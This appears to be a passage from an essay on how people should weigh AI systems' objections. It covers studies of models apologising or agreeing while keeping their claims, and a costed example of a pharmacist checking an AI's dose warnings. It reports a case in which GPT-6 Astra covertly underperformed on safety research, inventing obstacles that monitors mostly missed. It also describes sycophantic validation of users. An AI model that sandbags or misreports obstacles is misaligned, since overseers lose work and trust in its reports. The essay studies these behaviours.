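When users dispute their answers to everyday questions, models often keep their claims while apologising to, praising or agreeing with the user. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for facts, explanations and advice, then challenged the answers with prepared replies such as "That's completely false." They collected 32,340 responses and had another language model classify them. The challenged model validated the user in 85 per cent of responses, by apologising, praising them or agreeing in some way, yet it kept its original claim in 65 per cent. It softened the claim in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it with a different one in 1.5 per cent.

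An apology was a poor sign that the claim had changed, since 59 per cent of the responses with an apology kept the original claim. If the tenant tells a chatbot that it is wrong about the 30 days, it may reply that they are right to question this, apologise, and repeat that the limit is 30 days. A tenant who reads only the first sentence will think the chatbot agrees with them.

Models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 per cent of responses, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 per cent. Newer models have since been released. The classifier was not very reliable at distinguishing softened claims from unchanged ones, but it was better at distinguishing kept claims from dropped ones.

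### What people may learn from a retreat

Neither study involved real users, so neither shows how a model backing down affects people's folk theories. But suppose the tenant writes "That's baseless", without giving a reason, and the chatbot then agrees that the limit is 14 days. Someone who holds the reasoner theory may conclude that the chatbot reconsidered and found its first answer wrong. Someone else may conclude that it never had a view and just produces whatever fits the conversation, which is close to the pattern-matcher theory.

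Both could be drawing the wrong conclusion about the deposit. If a chatbot gives way equally often whether it is right or wrong, the fact that it gave way is not evidence against its first answer. In the medical arguments, GPT-4o gave way almost equally often in the two cases. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, about 96 per cent of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, so a user who talked a model out of its first answer would usually have made it abandon a correct one.

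The person who decides that the chatbot has no view has correctly noticed that its second answer depended on their tone and not on evidence. They would be wrong to assume the same about its first answer, which it gave before they had pushed it in any direction, and this assumption may lead them to dismiss its next objection before reading the reasons. A person who has seen the model change its answer under pressure several times would do better to record its first answer and give later agreement very little weight.

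### Yielding, dismissing and invented obstacles

An overseer who yields to every confident objection from a model is not checking it, because the model is making the decisions and the overseer is only approving them. Oversight therefore requires more than models that hold firm and people who listen more.

A model's objections may also be insincere. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles in some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was described as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but didn't find the exact cause. The company thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these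 tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring.

A researcher who held the reasoner theory and gave way to an obstacle the model had invented would have let the model decide which research got done. The theory might make this more likely, because someone who thinks of the model as a capable colleague will expect its technical objections to be sound.

An overseer can avoid this by dismissing every objection, but will then also dismiss the correct ones, as physicians did with many of CORA's corrections. Dismissing everything also makes it pointless to build models that speak up. If GPT-6 Astra had openly said it would not do a task, the researchers would have benefited from knowing this only if they took it seriously.

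One reply is that overseers should check a model's factual objection but keep the authority to decide what to do. This fits Article 14, which gives people the power to override an output without requiring them to use it. The overseer also doesn't need to settle whether the objection is sincere. If a model reports that a software library can't do what a researcher wants, the researcher can test the library and find out if the report is false, whether the model made an honest mistake or invented the obstacle.

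This works less well when the objection isn't about a fact. A model may report that a plan can't work when its real objection is that nobody should carry it out. Once a check has shown that the plan works, the overseer can ask whether the model also has an ethical objection and judge the reasons for it. Displays of distress don't help, since the robots' protests changed what people did without giving them anything to check. If a model does worse work without raising an objection, nothing prompts a check. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour, but the comparison between matched tasks measured it.

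Checks also take time. If every objection triggers one, frequent objections from a model can hold up the work even though people keep all the authority. When too many warnings are irrelevant, people dismiss them, as hospital staff do when they click through drug alerts. Whether a check is worthwhile therefore depends on the time and attention it takes and what it can prevent.

### When a check pays for itself

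Suppose a hospital pharmacist has approved a dose and an AI system objects that it is too high. The pharmacist can dismiss the objection, yield to it and lower the dose, or recalculate. Suppose that recalculating costs £20 of staff time and always gives the right answer. Lowering a dose that was correct costs £200, because the patient's treatment takes longer. Giving a dose that really is too high costs £5,000. (The figures are invented, and a real hospital would also have to consider deaths and serious injuries, which are harder to price.)

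If *p* is the chance that the objection is correct, the average costs are

dismissing = 5,000*p*

yielding = 200(1 − *p*)

checking = 20

| Chance that the objection is correct | Dismiss (£) | Yield (£) | Check (£) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10 | 200 | 20 | dismiss |
| 4% | 200 | 192 | 20 | check |
| 50% | 2,500 | 100 | 20 | check |
| 79% | 3,950 | 42 | 20 | check |
| 95% | 4,750 | 10 | 20 | yield |

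Checking is the best choice whenever the chance that the system's objection is correct is between 0.4 and 90 per cent. This range is so wide that pharmacists with very different folk theories should do the same thing. A pharmacist who thinks the system only strings words together may put the chance at 4 per cent, and one who thinks it has reasoned about the patient may put it at 79 per cent, but both should recalculate the dose. Their theories would lead to different actions only if one of them were almost certain that the system was wrong, or very confident that it was right.

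The result depends heavily on how accurate the recalculation is. Suppose it is right only 90 per cent of the time, and the objection had an even chance of being correct beforehand. If the recalculation supports the original dose, there is still a 10 per cent chance that the dose is too high. Dismissing the objection would then cost £500 on average, while lowering the dose would cost £180. The pharmacist should therefore lower the dose whichever dose the recalculation supports, so the £20 spent on checking could not have changed the decision.

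A second check can make the first one useful. If another pharmacist independently recalculates the dose and also supports it, the chance that it is too high falls to about 1.2 per cent. Dismissing the objection then costs about £61 on average, while yielding to it costs about £198. A policy of lowering the dose unless two people clear it costs about £74 per objection, including the checks, compared with £100 for always yielding. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but here the second person is worth having before anyone ignores the system, because wrongly ignoring it is the expensive mistake.

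Independence is hard to achieve, though. A colleague who has seen the first calculation may repeat its error, and two pharmacists who learned the same wrong rule will both clear the dose. Cost is a further difficulty with the physics problems, because checking a research calculation may take an expert a day. For such work, £20 would be far too low, and checking would pay over a much narrower range.

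In the bottom row of the table, where the system's objections are correct 95 per cent of the time, accepting them without checking costs half as much as checking them. This is awkward for anyone who wants a human check on AI. A hospital that never checked would save money while the system stayed accurate, but it would have no way of noticing if an update made the system worse.

The hospital could keep monitoring the model fairly cheaply by recalculating the dose for a random tenth of its objections. Each check costs £20 but saves £10 on average by preventing needless dose reductions, so the policy adds about £1 per objection. For every 1,000 objections, the hospital would check about 100 and expect to find five mistaken ones. If it found 30 instead, it would know to resume checking every objection.
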